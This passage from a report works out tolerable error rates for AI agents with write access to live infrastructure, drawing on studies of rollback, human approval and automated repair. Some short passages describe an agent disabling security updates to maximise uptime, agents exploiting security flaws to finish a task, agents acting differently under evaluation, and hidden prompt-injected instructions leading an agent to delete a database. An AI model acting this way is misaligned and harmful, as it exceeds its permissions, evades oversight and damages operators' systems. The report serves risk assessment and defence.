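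Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them, and lets the agent inspect and undo each step. In their test, agents undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks. Wu and colleagues got a weaker result when they tried YoloFS on their 102 hidden-harm tasks. The agent undid changes in 66, and the harm remained in 33 of the other 36. An agent that failed to foresee the damage may also fail to recognise it afterwards, so the agent alone should not decide whether to roll back. Separate health checks can trigger a rollback automatically, but they detect crashed servers far more reliably than errors such as a wrong invoice.

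Backups outside the agent's reach protect against permanent loss when everything else has failed. They make each harmful event less severe but don't change N, p or m. A backup is out of reach only if the agent can't find or use the credentials for it and deleting the original doesn't delete the copy. PocketOS's backups failed the second condition. Restoring a daily backup can still lose up to a day of work, and slow corruption may spread into every copy before anyone notices.

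### Human approval

People can notice things that no rule covers, such as a restart that would clash with a customer's product launch. But asking people to approve actions one by one has performed badly in recent studies.

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the display replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while an automatic check blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An agent that sought approval for 24,000 restarts a year would send about 66 requests a day.

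Human review also added little to the automatic check. Of the 116 commands that the check allowed, people blocked 6, or about 5%. They would have blocked about 16 if their misses had been independent of the check's. The commands that the check missed were also harder for people to catch, so multiplying the two miss rates would slightly overstate the combination's safety.

The study is limited because Anthropic sells the automatic check and because the testers had less to lose than they would have had on their own systems. Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of requests in normal use, but most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, which suggests that they look harder at plans, though they may reject many for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic still recommends that people review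 high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, but the study gives no reason to expect much from that review if they just click through requests.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described becoming less careful over time and skipping reviews under time pressure. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit more than trust, which weakens Microsoft's suggestion that administrators give an agent autonomy over the actions they consistently approve.

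Writing rules in advance did not stop people from letting an AI agent exceed its instructions in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a study of 113 people without a software background. They supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who judged each action separately let through about 40% of those seven, compared with about 60% for people who had first set their own rules. Of the 140 rules this second group set, 114 were "ask me", which postponed the decision, and they then approved most of what the agent asked. Engineers might set firmer rules, but they could also choose "ask me" whenever they are unsure.

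Reviewers may also lack the information they need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the facts needed to judge an action may lie outside it, as with Terraform's state file at DataTalks.Club.

Sending more actions to a person can even reduce safety, according to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), because each request uses up attention. If the guard refers a share s of harmful actions to a reviewer who wrongly approves a share h of them, then

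m = (1 − s) + s × h

If the guard refers every action and a tired reviewer approves 95% of the harmful ones, m is 0.95. If the guard refers only the riskiest actions, including 80% of the harmful ones, and an alert reviewer approves 30% of the harmful actions referred, m is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.44. Referring fewer actions more than halves the harm, even though a fifth of the harmful actions never reach a person.

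*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes deliberate delays before approval, rotating reviewers between tasks, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from quick approval. An operator could test whether such measures work by occasionally showing reviewers a dangerous command that will never run and counting how often they reject it.

Reviewers can also supervise without approving each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Interruption can help during a long series of changes, but it would not have helped PocketOS, where a single call did the damage.

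### Automated repair in 2026

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on AI agents in network and cloud operations up to August 2026. It found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, and much less complete evidence for agents that change live systems. Three studies from 2026 measured automated repair directly, two on test applications and one in live operation.

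In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (July 2026), Dai, Yan and colleagues treat repair as a decision about whether to act at all. Their software can carry out one of 12 repairs, call an engineer, wait for more evidence or do nothing. It scores each repair on how far the effects could spread, how hard it would be to undo and how uncertain the prediction is, and rejects any repair that exceeds the limit on one of these. Restarting a database and clearing a cache might both have a 70% chance of success, but the restart affects far more services and is much harder to reverse.

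The researchers injected 11 kinds of fault into Train Ticket, a test application with 41 services, and trained the software on records from a simulated operator. They counted a repair as false if it failed or made things worse. The false repair rate was 18.3% for a fixed runbook, which prescribes one repair for each type of fault, and 21.4% for a language model without safety checks. The new software lowered the rate to 11.2% and raised the share of incidents resolved from 76.1% to 78.6%, but it sent 36.5% of decisions to an engineer, while the runbook sent none. When the researchers adjusted four competing methods to call engineers about as often, the false repair rates of those methods were 13.8% to 14.8%, compared with 11.4% for the new software.

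The paper's formula suggests that the 11.2% is a share of all decisions. If so, the comparison with the runbook makes the software look better than it is. At most 63.5% of the decisions led to an automatic repair, so at least 17.6% of those repairs would be false, about the same share as with the runbook. Most of the improvement over the runbook would then come from the software acting less often.

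The software also exceeded its own safety limits on false repairs, reaching a rate of 11.2% when the limit was 10% and 7.8% when it was 5%. It is designed to call engineers less often when they are busy, and under heavy load it called them for only 2.8% of decisions. Dai and colleagues don't report the false repair rate under heavy load, or how many false repairs made an incident worse rather than merely failing.

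Cai, Yu and colleagues tested a system called GuardedAct on a social-network test application in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (September 2026). They injected five kinds of fault and ran 100 trials of each. GuardedAct limits a language model to five types of action, such as restarting a service or restoring an earlier configuration. It tries each action in a simplified simulation and carries it out only if the predicted damage is small or easy to reverse.

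| Method | Healthy services harmed by the repair | Trials that recovered within five minutes | Actions sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model acting directly | 25.6% | 64.0% | 0% |
| Fixed runbook | 19.8% | 66.0% | 0% |
| Language model limited to five types of action | 14.2% | 78.0% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 5.2% | 87.4% | 35.0% |

Limiting the types of action accounted for more than half of the reduction in harm, and it takes much less work than building a simulation. The simulation and human review together accounted for the rest. Cai and colleagues don't say who reviewed the 35% of actions or how many mistakes the reviewers made. Recovery took 61.4 seconds on average, which leaves little time for an engineer to read and consider a proposal.

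GuardedAct's safety score compares each action's predicted damage with that of the most damaging action proposed for the same incident, so if every proposal is dangerous, the least dangerous one can still pass. An operator could correct this with a fixed upper limit on predicted damage. The simulation also relies on a complete map of how services depend on one another, and it can approve a harmless-looking repair to the wrong service. The language model was about as capable as GPT-4, so a newer one might do better without a guard.

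The evidence from live operation comes from *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), an account published in June by an engineer at Microsoft's Azure cloud business. Separate agents classify a network incident, plan a repair, carry it out and check the result. The system limits how many devices an agent can affect at once, saves each device's configuration before changing it and restores it if the checks fail. Agents gain independence for one category of incident at a time, and lose it automatically if their failure rate in that category rises too far.

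The system resolved more than 90% of well-understood incidents without human help, taking minutes where people had taken hours. It made unnecessary repairs in fewer than 5% of cases, none of which visibly affected customers, and no critical incident occurred. Unlike the two test applications, this was a working network with real faults, so the results show that automated repair can operate at scale.

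Malik doesn't report enough to show how safe the system is. He gives no number of incidents or repairs, no exact period and no detailed figures for the human baseline. Without the number of repairs, nobody can apply the rule of three to the record of no customer harm. The 5% covers needless repairs, not wrong repairs to real faults. Important decisions also require several runs of AI models to agree, but Malik doesn't report how often the runs agreed on a wrong answer.

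## Setting a threshold for a particular use

Before an operator lets an AI agent change a live system, it can work out how often the agent may be wrong. The calculation starts from the harm people could suffer and works back to an error rate for the AI:

1. Name the harmful event and the people who would bear it. Engineers can count the times a customer permanently loses records, but not the times an agent "behaves badly".
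2. Set the tolerable frequency, F, in events a year. An impact tolerance can define how bad an event must be to count, and ALARP or the record of the engineers who did the work before can help to set the frequency.
3. Count the actions a year, N, that could cause the event.
4. Credit the protections. Let m be the share of harmful actions that gets past all of them, or 1 if there are none. A protection earns credit only for what someone has measured or can demonstrate from its design.
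5. Derive the error rate allowed to the AI: p ≤ F / (N × m).
6. Check that someone can show this rate. By the rule of three, that takes about 3/p tests without a failure, for 95% confidence.
7. Decide in advance which events will end the agent's permission and which changes will require new tests.

A mistake in the first step, naming the harms, makes the later steps unreliable. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, gives the example of an agent told to maximise uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. An operator who had named only outages as harmful would count that agent as a success. Each kind of harm needs its own calculation, and if disk faults or engineers can cause the same harm, the agent should get only part of the total allowance for it.

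### An agent with 10,000 write actions a year

Suppose a payroll company lets an agent resize databases, clear out old files and apply routine fixes, and the agent makes 10,000 write actions a year. The harmful event is the permanent loss of a client's payroll records, and much of the harm falls on the client's employees, who may go unpaid. After consulting its clients, the company decides to tolerate an average of one such loss from the agent every 20 years. That means about a 5% chance of a loss each year, including the first, and nearly a two in three chance of at least one over 20 years.

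Without any protection, the allowed error rate is

p ≤ 0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005, or 5 in a million

To show that its failure rate is at most 5 in a million, the agent would have to pass 600,000 tests without a failure. This would take 60 years in live operation, but only about six weeks in simulation with 100 copies of the agent each taking ten minutes per test. The main obstacle is that the simulator may leave out conditions that occur in live operation. If those conditions make up just 1 in 100,000 live actions, and the agent might fail in all of them, then passing more simulated tests cannot show that it meets the limit, because those failures alone could reach 10 in a million.

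Now suppose that a guard checks every action and misses 1 harmful action in 100:

p ≤ 0.05 / (10,000 × 0.01) = 0.0005, or 5 in 10,000

The agent now needs about 6,000 clean tests. The simulator can also be less complete. If it leaves out 1 in 10,000 live actions, the company can allow for that by running 7,500 tests.

The company also needs evidence that the guard works. By the same rule, the guard must catch 300 harmful actions out of 300 to support a miss rate of 1 in 100. An agent that just meets its limit proposes a harmful action in 5 of every 10,000 runs, so collecting 300 real harmful actions would take 600,000 runs, as many as it would take to prove the agent safe without a guard. The two numbers match whatever the guard's miss rate, because the runs needed are (3/m)/p, which equals 3N/F. A guard therefore saves testing only if the company can get its evidence another way. Engineers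 can plant harmful actions, if these are as hard to spot as real ones, or choose a guard simple enough to check by inspection, such as a storage service that refuses every deletion.

If the company has 95% confidence in each claim separately, it can count on only 90% confidence that both are true. To raise that to 95%, it would need about 7,400 clean tests of the agent and 370 of the guard.

An agent also has to propose harmful actions much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. At half the permitted rate, it would get through 6,000 tests without a failure only 22% of the time, and at a tenth of the permitted rate, 74% of the time. A company that expects its agent to be only slightly below the limit should plan a longer series of tests that allows a few failures.

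### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input of the guarded case at a time.

| Change | Harmful actions the agent may propose | Clean tests of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 in 10,000 | 6,000 |
| The agent takes 20,000 actions a year | 2.5 in 10,000 | 12,000 |
| The company tolerates one loss in 100 years | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| The guard misses 5 harmful actions in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
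| The guard misses 17 in 100 | 3 in 100,000 | 102,000 |
| Only 1,000 of the actions could destroy data | 5 in 1,000 | 600 |
| Backups turn nine losses in ten into short outages | 5 in 1,000 | 600 |

Because the formula only multiplies and divides, doubling any input doubles or halves the answer. The company can count actions from its logs to within a few per cent, and it chooses the tolerable frequency itself, but the guard's miss rate is much less certain. If the company assumed a miss rate of 1% and the actual rate was 17%, as it was for Anthropic's guard on real harmful actions, it would lose its data about once every 14 months instead of once every 20 years.

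Permissions are the easiest input to improve. If the agent needs the ability to destroy data for only 1,000 of its 10,000 actions, removing that ability from the rest cuts the required testing tenfold. The 600 tests must then all use actions that can destroy data, because a clean record on harmless actions would not be evidence about deletions.

### When to withdraw the agent or test it again

A guarded agent that just meets its limit proposes about five harmful actions a year, and the guard blocks nearly all of them. If an engineer checks which blocked actions would have done harm, the company can detect a worsening agent long before it loses any data. The company could suspend write access after three harmful proposals in one month, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the agent were at its limit. Such a month would still occur by chance in about one year in ten, but a false suspension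 does little harm if engineers can take over the work. The company should also suspend the agent after one permanent loss, even though it had agreed to tolerate one in 20 years, because a loss in the first year is more likely if the estimate was wrong.

Any change to the model, prompt, tools or permissions calls for new tests. A change in volume calls for a new calculation, because at 20,000 actions the old evidence no longer supports the limit. A provider's changes can be easy to miss. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns American power companies that a vendor's model update can change how a tool behaves without altering the configuration record that grid security rules require. A company can guard against this by asking the vendor for notice of updates, staying on a fixed version where it can, and running a short set of standard tests every day.

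ASD's ACSC recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it does something unexpected, and a way to return to an earlier version that behaved well. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that the American agencies NIST, CISA and NSA listed ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for preparing for, detecting, handling and reporting incidents with rogue agents.

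### Severity, reversibility, speed, detectability and scale

The tolerable frequency of a loss depends on its severity. A loss that would affect ten times as many people should be at least ten times rarer, and rarer still if people would mind one large accident more than ten small ones. Harm that somebody can undo in an hour doesn't count towards the limit on permanent losses, but it should count as reversible only after engineers have tested a restore.

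A protection can count only if it works fast enough to prevent or limit the harm. A monitor that alerts an engineer within five minutes does not help when a single call deletes a database, as at PocketOS, but it could help a good deal with an agent that changes one server every ten minutes.

Errors do more damage the longer they go unnoticed. If the payroll agent breaks a tax calculation that affects 50 payslips a day, a company that notices after one day has 50 to correct, while one that takes 90 days has 4,500. The company that takes 90 days would need such errors to be 90 times rarer to expect the same number of wrong payslips. Checking a sample of payslips every evening would probably be cheaper.

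A loss limit that is reasonable for one customer can be too high for a supplier with many customers. If 1,000 companies run the same agent and each tolerates one loss in 20 years, that limit allows about 50 losses a year in total. A bad update could cause many of them in the same week. The supplier therefore needs its own limit on total losses.

ASD's ACSC advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It says high-impact actions, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records, should require human approval, and that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need it. It also warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, which limits how far such approval can be relied on.

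### From a system target to a model metric

The payroll company's limit applies to harmful actions, whereas developers usually report accuracy or task success. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to get from a system target to the right metric, using a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A camera films the scene ahead, and a neural network looks for the sign in each image. The system issues a warning if the network finds the sign in enough of 12 images. (The full design can also brake the aircraft, but Pai considers only the warning.)

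The pilots should see the sign themselves, so a missing warning is only a minor failure. An earlier safety assessment allowed the network to cause 4 such failures in 10,000 flights by missing signs. An aircraft encounters two signs on an average flight, so Pai halves this figure to set a target of 2 missed signs in 10,000.

Pai requires the system to confirm a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so the system fails if the network misses it in 7 or more. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability q, independently of the others, then

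P(system misses the sign) = Σ C(12, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The result equals the target when q is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, which gives about 5 missed signs in 100,000. A network that misses one image in ten can therefore be good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000. To measure the network's error rate closely enough, Pai calculates that testers need about 26,000 independent images.

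The relevant metric is the miss rate, the share of images containing a sign in which the network fails to find it. (The share in which it succeeds is called recall.) Accuracy also includes results on images without signs. If 1% of images contain a sign, a network that never finds one is useless but 99% accurate. A network that finds 90% of the signs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the empty images meets Pai's requirement, but its accuracy is slightly lower, at 98.9%. An agent's task success rate has the same weakness, because harmless refusals and deletions both count as failures.

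The weak point is the assumption that the images are independent. Twelve images taken a moment apart look much alike, and fog or a dirty lens could hide the sign in all of them. In the worst case, a network with a 10% miss rate would miss the sign in either all 12 images or none, so the system would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the target. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent but argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting requirements, as long as testers do not rely on it to verify them. Testing the whole system is therefore essential, because a network can meet the limit for single images while the system misses its target. By the rule of three, testers would need about 15,000 separate approaches to a sign without a missed warning to verify that the system meets the target.

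Pai also leaves false alarms for later work and says that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic. Pilots who hear too many false warnings may start to ignore the real ones.

### Guidance for industrial plants and power grids

The most detailed official advice on AI in industrial plants is the December 2025 guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies. It gives examples of AI uses for each level of an industrial network.

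| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Controllers of a single process | Small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of a single process | Warning operators of early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and making recommendations to operators |
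| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Agents and language models that improve workflows, and analysis of plant and office data for threats |

The level shows where the AI runs, but not how much harm it can do. A level 1 model that only raises an alarm may not need as strict a threshold as a level 4 agent that can cancel a safety inspection.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They also tell operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance or safety falls too low. They don't suggest values, and the same values are unlikely to suit both a water pump and a turbine. Returning to manual control requires staff who can still run the plant themselves, and the agencies warn that staff may lose that ability if they rely heavily on AI. An operator could test whether staff can still run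 the plant by switching the AI off for a planned shift.

The agencies' later guidance on agents, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, is stricter. It covers critical infrastructure as well as ordinary businesses and recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Both documents are advisory.

North American power companies also have to follow the mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection standards of NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability. These standards neither endorse nor prohibit AI, a practitioner's post on Energy Central points out, because almost all of them predate generative AI. The standards can still apply to AI. Staff of FERC, the federal energy regulator, raised AI tools' access to protected systems in their report on the 2026 audits, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. But rules about access don't set an acceptable error rate,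 so a power company has to set its own.

Other organisations in the sector mainly describe AI as an aid to people. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes machine learning as a source of recommendations for its operators. In a March talk, Texas RE (2026), which oversees compliance with NERC's standards in the region, described AI as applied statistics that supports human decisions. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) assesses uses of AI in electricity networks by their consequences, and a threshold calculation also has to begin with consequences.

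### Four other uses

The same procedure gives very different thresholds for other uses. The inputs in this table are illustrative.

| Use | Harmful event and tolerable frequency | Occasions for error | Protections | AI error rate allowed | Clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising alerts | Late response to an omitted alarm, once a year | 200 critical alarms a year | Operators notice half of the omissions | 1 in 100 | 300 alarms |
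| Proposing configuration for review | Harmful change reaches production, twice a year | 2,000 proposals a year | Tests and reviewers together miss 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 300 proposals |
| Predicting generator maintenance | Breakdown after a missed fault, twice a year | 20 developing faults a year | None | 1 in 10 | 30 faults |
| Commanding a protective shutdown | Explosion, once in 20,000 years | One dangerous pressure rise in five years | None | 1 in 4,000 | 12,000 pressure rises |

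EPRI (2026), an American electricity research institute, has built a real example of the first use. Its application, aLLarMa, lets people ask a language model about live and archived grid alarms and operating data. An operator can test such a tool by replaying old alarms. At 200 critical alarms a year, the 300 in the table would require an 18-month archive. The protection may weaken over time, however. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that people who depend on AI can miss safety information that the AI has missed. If operators stopped reading the full list of alarms, the allowed rate would fall to 1 in 200, and the test would need 600 alarms.

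For proposed configuration changes, the table assumes that automatic tests miss one harmful change in five and that reviewers miss half of those. This may overestimate the reviewers. If they stopped only 13.6% of the harmful changes that reached them, like the testers in Anthropic's study, the limit would tighten to about 1 in 170. Demonstrating that the system meets it would then take 520 proposals, which the team would produce in about three months. This is feasible even with poor reviewers because the automatic tests catch most harmful changes and the company can tolerate two harmful changes a year.

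In an example from CISA and ASD's ACSC, a fictional company wants to detect generator failures 30 days in advance, reduce downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and improve overall equipment effectiveness by 10%. Data collection may use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth, and false alarms must be "rare". These are good targets for deciding whether to buy the system, but they don't limit how many failures it may miss. The only risk the agencies name in the example is replacing equipment too early. If breakdowns caused all the downtime and each lasted equally long, a model that prevented one in four breakdowns would meet the downtime target while missing the other three.

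Missed faults matter less if the company keeps its scheduled inspections, since the model then only adds warnings. If the company drops the inspections to save money, it needs a limit on missed faults, such as the 1 in 10 in the table. It also needs a limit on false alarms. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend comparing the number of false alarms with the number of true ones. For example, a model that checks 40 generators daily makes 14,600 predictions a year. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it raises about 146 false alarms and 18 true ones, so only about one alarm in nine is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 800.

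The shutdown system has the strictest threshold and the least evidence. If dangerous pressure rises happen once every five years, observing 12,000 of them would take 60,000 years. Engineers could simulate them, but would have to trust the simulator in rare, violent conditions that nobody has recorded well. A model that decided every second whether to shut the plant down would also make 31.5 million decisions a year, so even allowing one needless shutdown a year would require an error rate of about 1 in 31.5 million. Engineers can't relax the threshold by counting on later protection, because the shutdown system is the last one.

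CISA and ASD's ACSC reach the same conclusion without a calculation. They judge that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology. A plant could keep its conventional shutdown system and let an AI model request an earlier stop. If the model failed to request one, the plant would be no less safe than before, so the threshold would only need to limit needless stops.

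### Where no threshold can be shown

Sometimes the calculated limit on an agent's error rate is too low for anyone to demonstrate. Suppose a grid operator would tolerate its agent causing one regional blackout in 10,000 years, and the agent takes 10,000 actions a year that could cause one. The agent could then make such an error at most once in 100 million actions. A guard that misses 1 in 100 of these errors would raise the limit to 1 in a million, but demonstrating that rate would still take 3 million tests without an error, in a simulator that left out almost nothing.

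An error rate is also a poor guide to risk when an attacker chooses the input. ASD's ACSC describe how someone can hide instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads. If only one wording in 10,000 makes the agent delete a database, ordinary users may never write it, but an attacker can keep trying until it works and then reuse it. Because the agent's average behaviour gives no protection against such an attack, the operator has to limit what a deceived agent could do.

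Tests can also fail to represent live use because, as ASD's ACSC warns, agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. It adds that current evaluations capture real conditions only partly and can give different results after minor changes of wording, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". That is a fair description for a claimed rate like 5 in a million, but it is too pessimistic for a tool that proposes configuration, because a few hundred real proposals can be enough to validate it.

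In these cases, the operator would do better to take away the permission, leave the action to conventional software, or add a protection that engineers can verify from its design than to do more testing. The payroll company, for example, could set its storage service to keep every deleted database for 30 days and give the agent no way to shorten that period. A wrong deletion would then become permanent only if nobody noticed it for a month, and clients who can't open their payroll records are likely to complain much sooner.

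## Arguments for and against "safe enough" as the standard

The case for "safe enough" rests on three premises: no system is free of risk, the people and tools that run production infrastructure today also fail, and keeping AI out has drawbacks. It concludes that an operator should accept an AI system once its risk is tolerable. Most objections are to how companies apply this conclusion, but the premises also justify a weaker conclusion than they seem to.

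### No system is free of risk

This premise is true, and it defeats any demand that an AI agent never fail, but it doesn't show that a particular risk is worth taking. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% a decade. No bridge from either period is free of risk, so the premise can't help anyone choose between them.

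### Existing operators and tools also fail

Amazon made a similar argument when it said that any developer tool could have caused its outage. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) rejects average human performance as a threshold for AI in defence because AI failures are "distinctly and unpredictably different" from human ones.

It makes sense to compare outcomes, since a customer who has lost records may not care whether a person or an agent deleted them. However, companies designed their reviews and permissions around human mistakes, so an agent's mistakes may get past them more often. Suppose engineers make ten potentially harmful errors a year and the checks catch nine. If an agent makes only five but the checks catch three, two errors cause harm instead of one.

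The result also depends on which people the company compares the agent with. They should be its own on-call engineers, working the hours and using the tools they would in practice. Fischhoff's point is that acceptability depends on the alternatives, and one alternative is to give those engineers a read-only agent. An agent with write access should therefore have to do better than engineers with a read-only agent, not just engineers working alone.

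The tasks being compared also have to be similar in difficulty. Suppose engineers make a harmful error on 1 in 1,000 routine tasks and 1 in 50 difficult ones, while an agent does so on 1 in 500 and 1 in 20. The agent's error rate is at least twice as high on both kinds of task. But if 99% of the agent's tasks are routine and half of the engineers' tasks are difficult, the agent's overall error rate is about 1 in 400 and the engineers' is about 1 in 95, which makes the agent look about four times safer.

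Averages can also hide the worst errors. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that an AI system's failure in production can spread much further and faster than a human operator's. An agent that performs better than human operators on average may therefore still cause a company's largest outage ever.

### What a steady revert rate leaves out

Some of the best evidence that AI-written changes are no worse than human ones comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests each merged.

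Monthly pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. He and his colleagues estimate that AI caused at least a 1.5-fold increase and at most the whole 2.09-fold increase.

This gives only limited support for treating AI-written code as safe enough, because developers often repair a defect with a new change instead of reverting the old one. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the estimated number of bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. He and colleagues had no records showing whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones written by AI. They also acknowledge that revert rates miss undiscovered defects, production incidents and code that becomes harder to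 maintain.

The company's number of pull requests also grew by a factor of 3.1, so even if the revert rate had stayed constant, its users would have been exposed to about three times as many changes that had to be undone.

Somebody also has to notice a fault before reverting it, and people were checking less. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they cannot rule out slower damage. Their result also applies only to code, which a developer can usually revert, so it is not evidence about an agent that deletes a database directly.

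### Delay has costs

Refusing useful AI can prolong outages. Google's investigation dashboards use AI to gather evidence for the engineer on call. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that the dashboards cut the average time to mitigate the incidents they support by about 44%. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds first when the company's system for building and testing software fails. The agent posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and most of its fixes are pull requests that an engineer reviews and merges. Both companies sell AI. In both cases a person usually decides what to change, so the figures show the harm of going without AI advice, but not the harm of withholding write access.

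Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that companies should go further and make agents the first responders to production alerts. Engineers set alert thresholds high because every alert interrupts somebody. An agent could investigate thousands of weak signals, such as a 3% rise in response times, without interrupting an engineer each time, and could catch problems before they became outages. It would fix what it could and call an engineer only when stuck, handing over the evidence it had gathered.

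Tane is building a company on this idea and gives no failure rates. The essay's recommended trial is much more cautious than its conclusion. A team gives an agent read access to the data behind one noisy alert, then spends two weeks counting how often engineers find something it missed. The trial can't show whether the agent's repairs would be safe, because the agent makes no repairs during it. Investigating more signals may not help either. The problems Budichenko (2026) lists in *AI Agents for Incident Response* include agents digging too deeply into low-priority alerts and getting overwhelmed by context.

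Lorin Hochstein, the engineer who writes Surfing Complexity, replied to Tane the next day. He expects agents to resolve many incidents, but doubts that they will always call for help when an incident is beyond them. An agent may instead try one repair after another and make the outage worse. Engineers who join late then have to understand both the original fault and the agent's changes, possibly while it is still making more. He also expects agents to become less predictable as they become more capable. A colleague who exploited unknown security flaws to finish a task would seem unreasonable, but agents did something similar in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

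Tane and Hochstein can both be right. Suppose a service has 100 outages a year and engineers end each one in an hour. An agent ends 90 of them in ten minutes but turns the other ten into five-hour outages. Total downtime falls from 100 hours to 65. But if the operator's impact tolerance is four hours, outages now exceed it ten times a year instead of never. The agent would benefit customers who mind many short interruptions but harm those who can't survive a long one.

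Google's AI Operator could produce the sequence that Hochstein fears, because it investigates again and plans another repair if the first one fails. As protection, the agent passes its whole investigation to an engineer when it gives up, and engineers can pause every agent's actions with a "red button". However, Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that don't scale, and engineers would need those skills after pressing the button. A company running such an agent could limit it to one or two attempts per incident and have engineers practise taking over halfway through a failed repair.

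### A missing number, set by those who profit

A company can call an agent safe enough without stating how often it may fail. Khlaaf and Myers West find the same omission in AI developers' safety frameworks. For example, the frameworks claim that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", but do not define a catastrophe or give a probability.

One reply to this objection is to require a numerical limit on risk. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a useful form, the societal risk curve, which sets a maximum yearly frequency for each size of harm. A hospital, for example, might tolerate a ten-minute failure of its appointment system once a month but a full-day failure only once in 50 years. However, a company can publish an impressive number without evidence, so requiring one answers the objection only if outsiders can check it.

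The company that sets the limit on acceptable risk usually profits from a lax one. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Starr's view that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk, and elected representatives and regulators decide how much to accept. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that companies lack independence and represent few people beyond those with an economic stake in them. It also warns that companies' internal routines can filter out information about risk that a regulator needs.

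Companies can reply that they understand their own systems best and that no regulator could set a limit for every agent. The essay treats their expertise as necessary but not sufficient, and recommends including outsiders in the decisions. Engineers could estimate how often an agent will lose data, and the people who would bear the loss could help decide whether that rate is acceptable. Large customers can negotiate this in a contract, but patients can't, so a regulator or the hospital's board has to represent them.

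Khlaaf and Myers West also fear that competition will lower safety standards. They argue that AI developers use a supposed arms race with China to justify deploying less dependable systems in defence. No public body has agreed on a tolerable risk, so the developers' own risk thresholds become the default. Military standards can influence civilian ones, so lax thresholds may later spread to critical infrastructure such as energy. Similar pressure could arise in cloud computing, where a supplier that tests each agent for three months may lose customers to one that tests for two weeks, and then shorten its own tests.

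The paper's evidence consists mainly of developers' frameworks and public statements, and of military systems that it considers poorly tested. It doesn't measure how thresholds have changed over time, so a race to lower them is a plausible prediction, not an established trend. The paper favours keeping thresholds. It uses the ISO/IEC definition of safety and argues that public bodies should set the tolerable level of risk. A legal minimum would stop suppliers from competing by going below it.

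### Small breaches become normal

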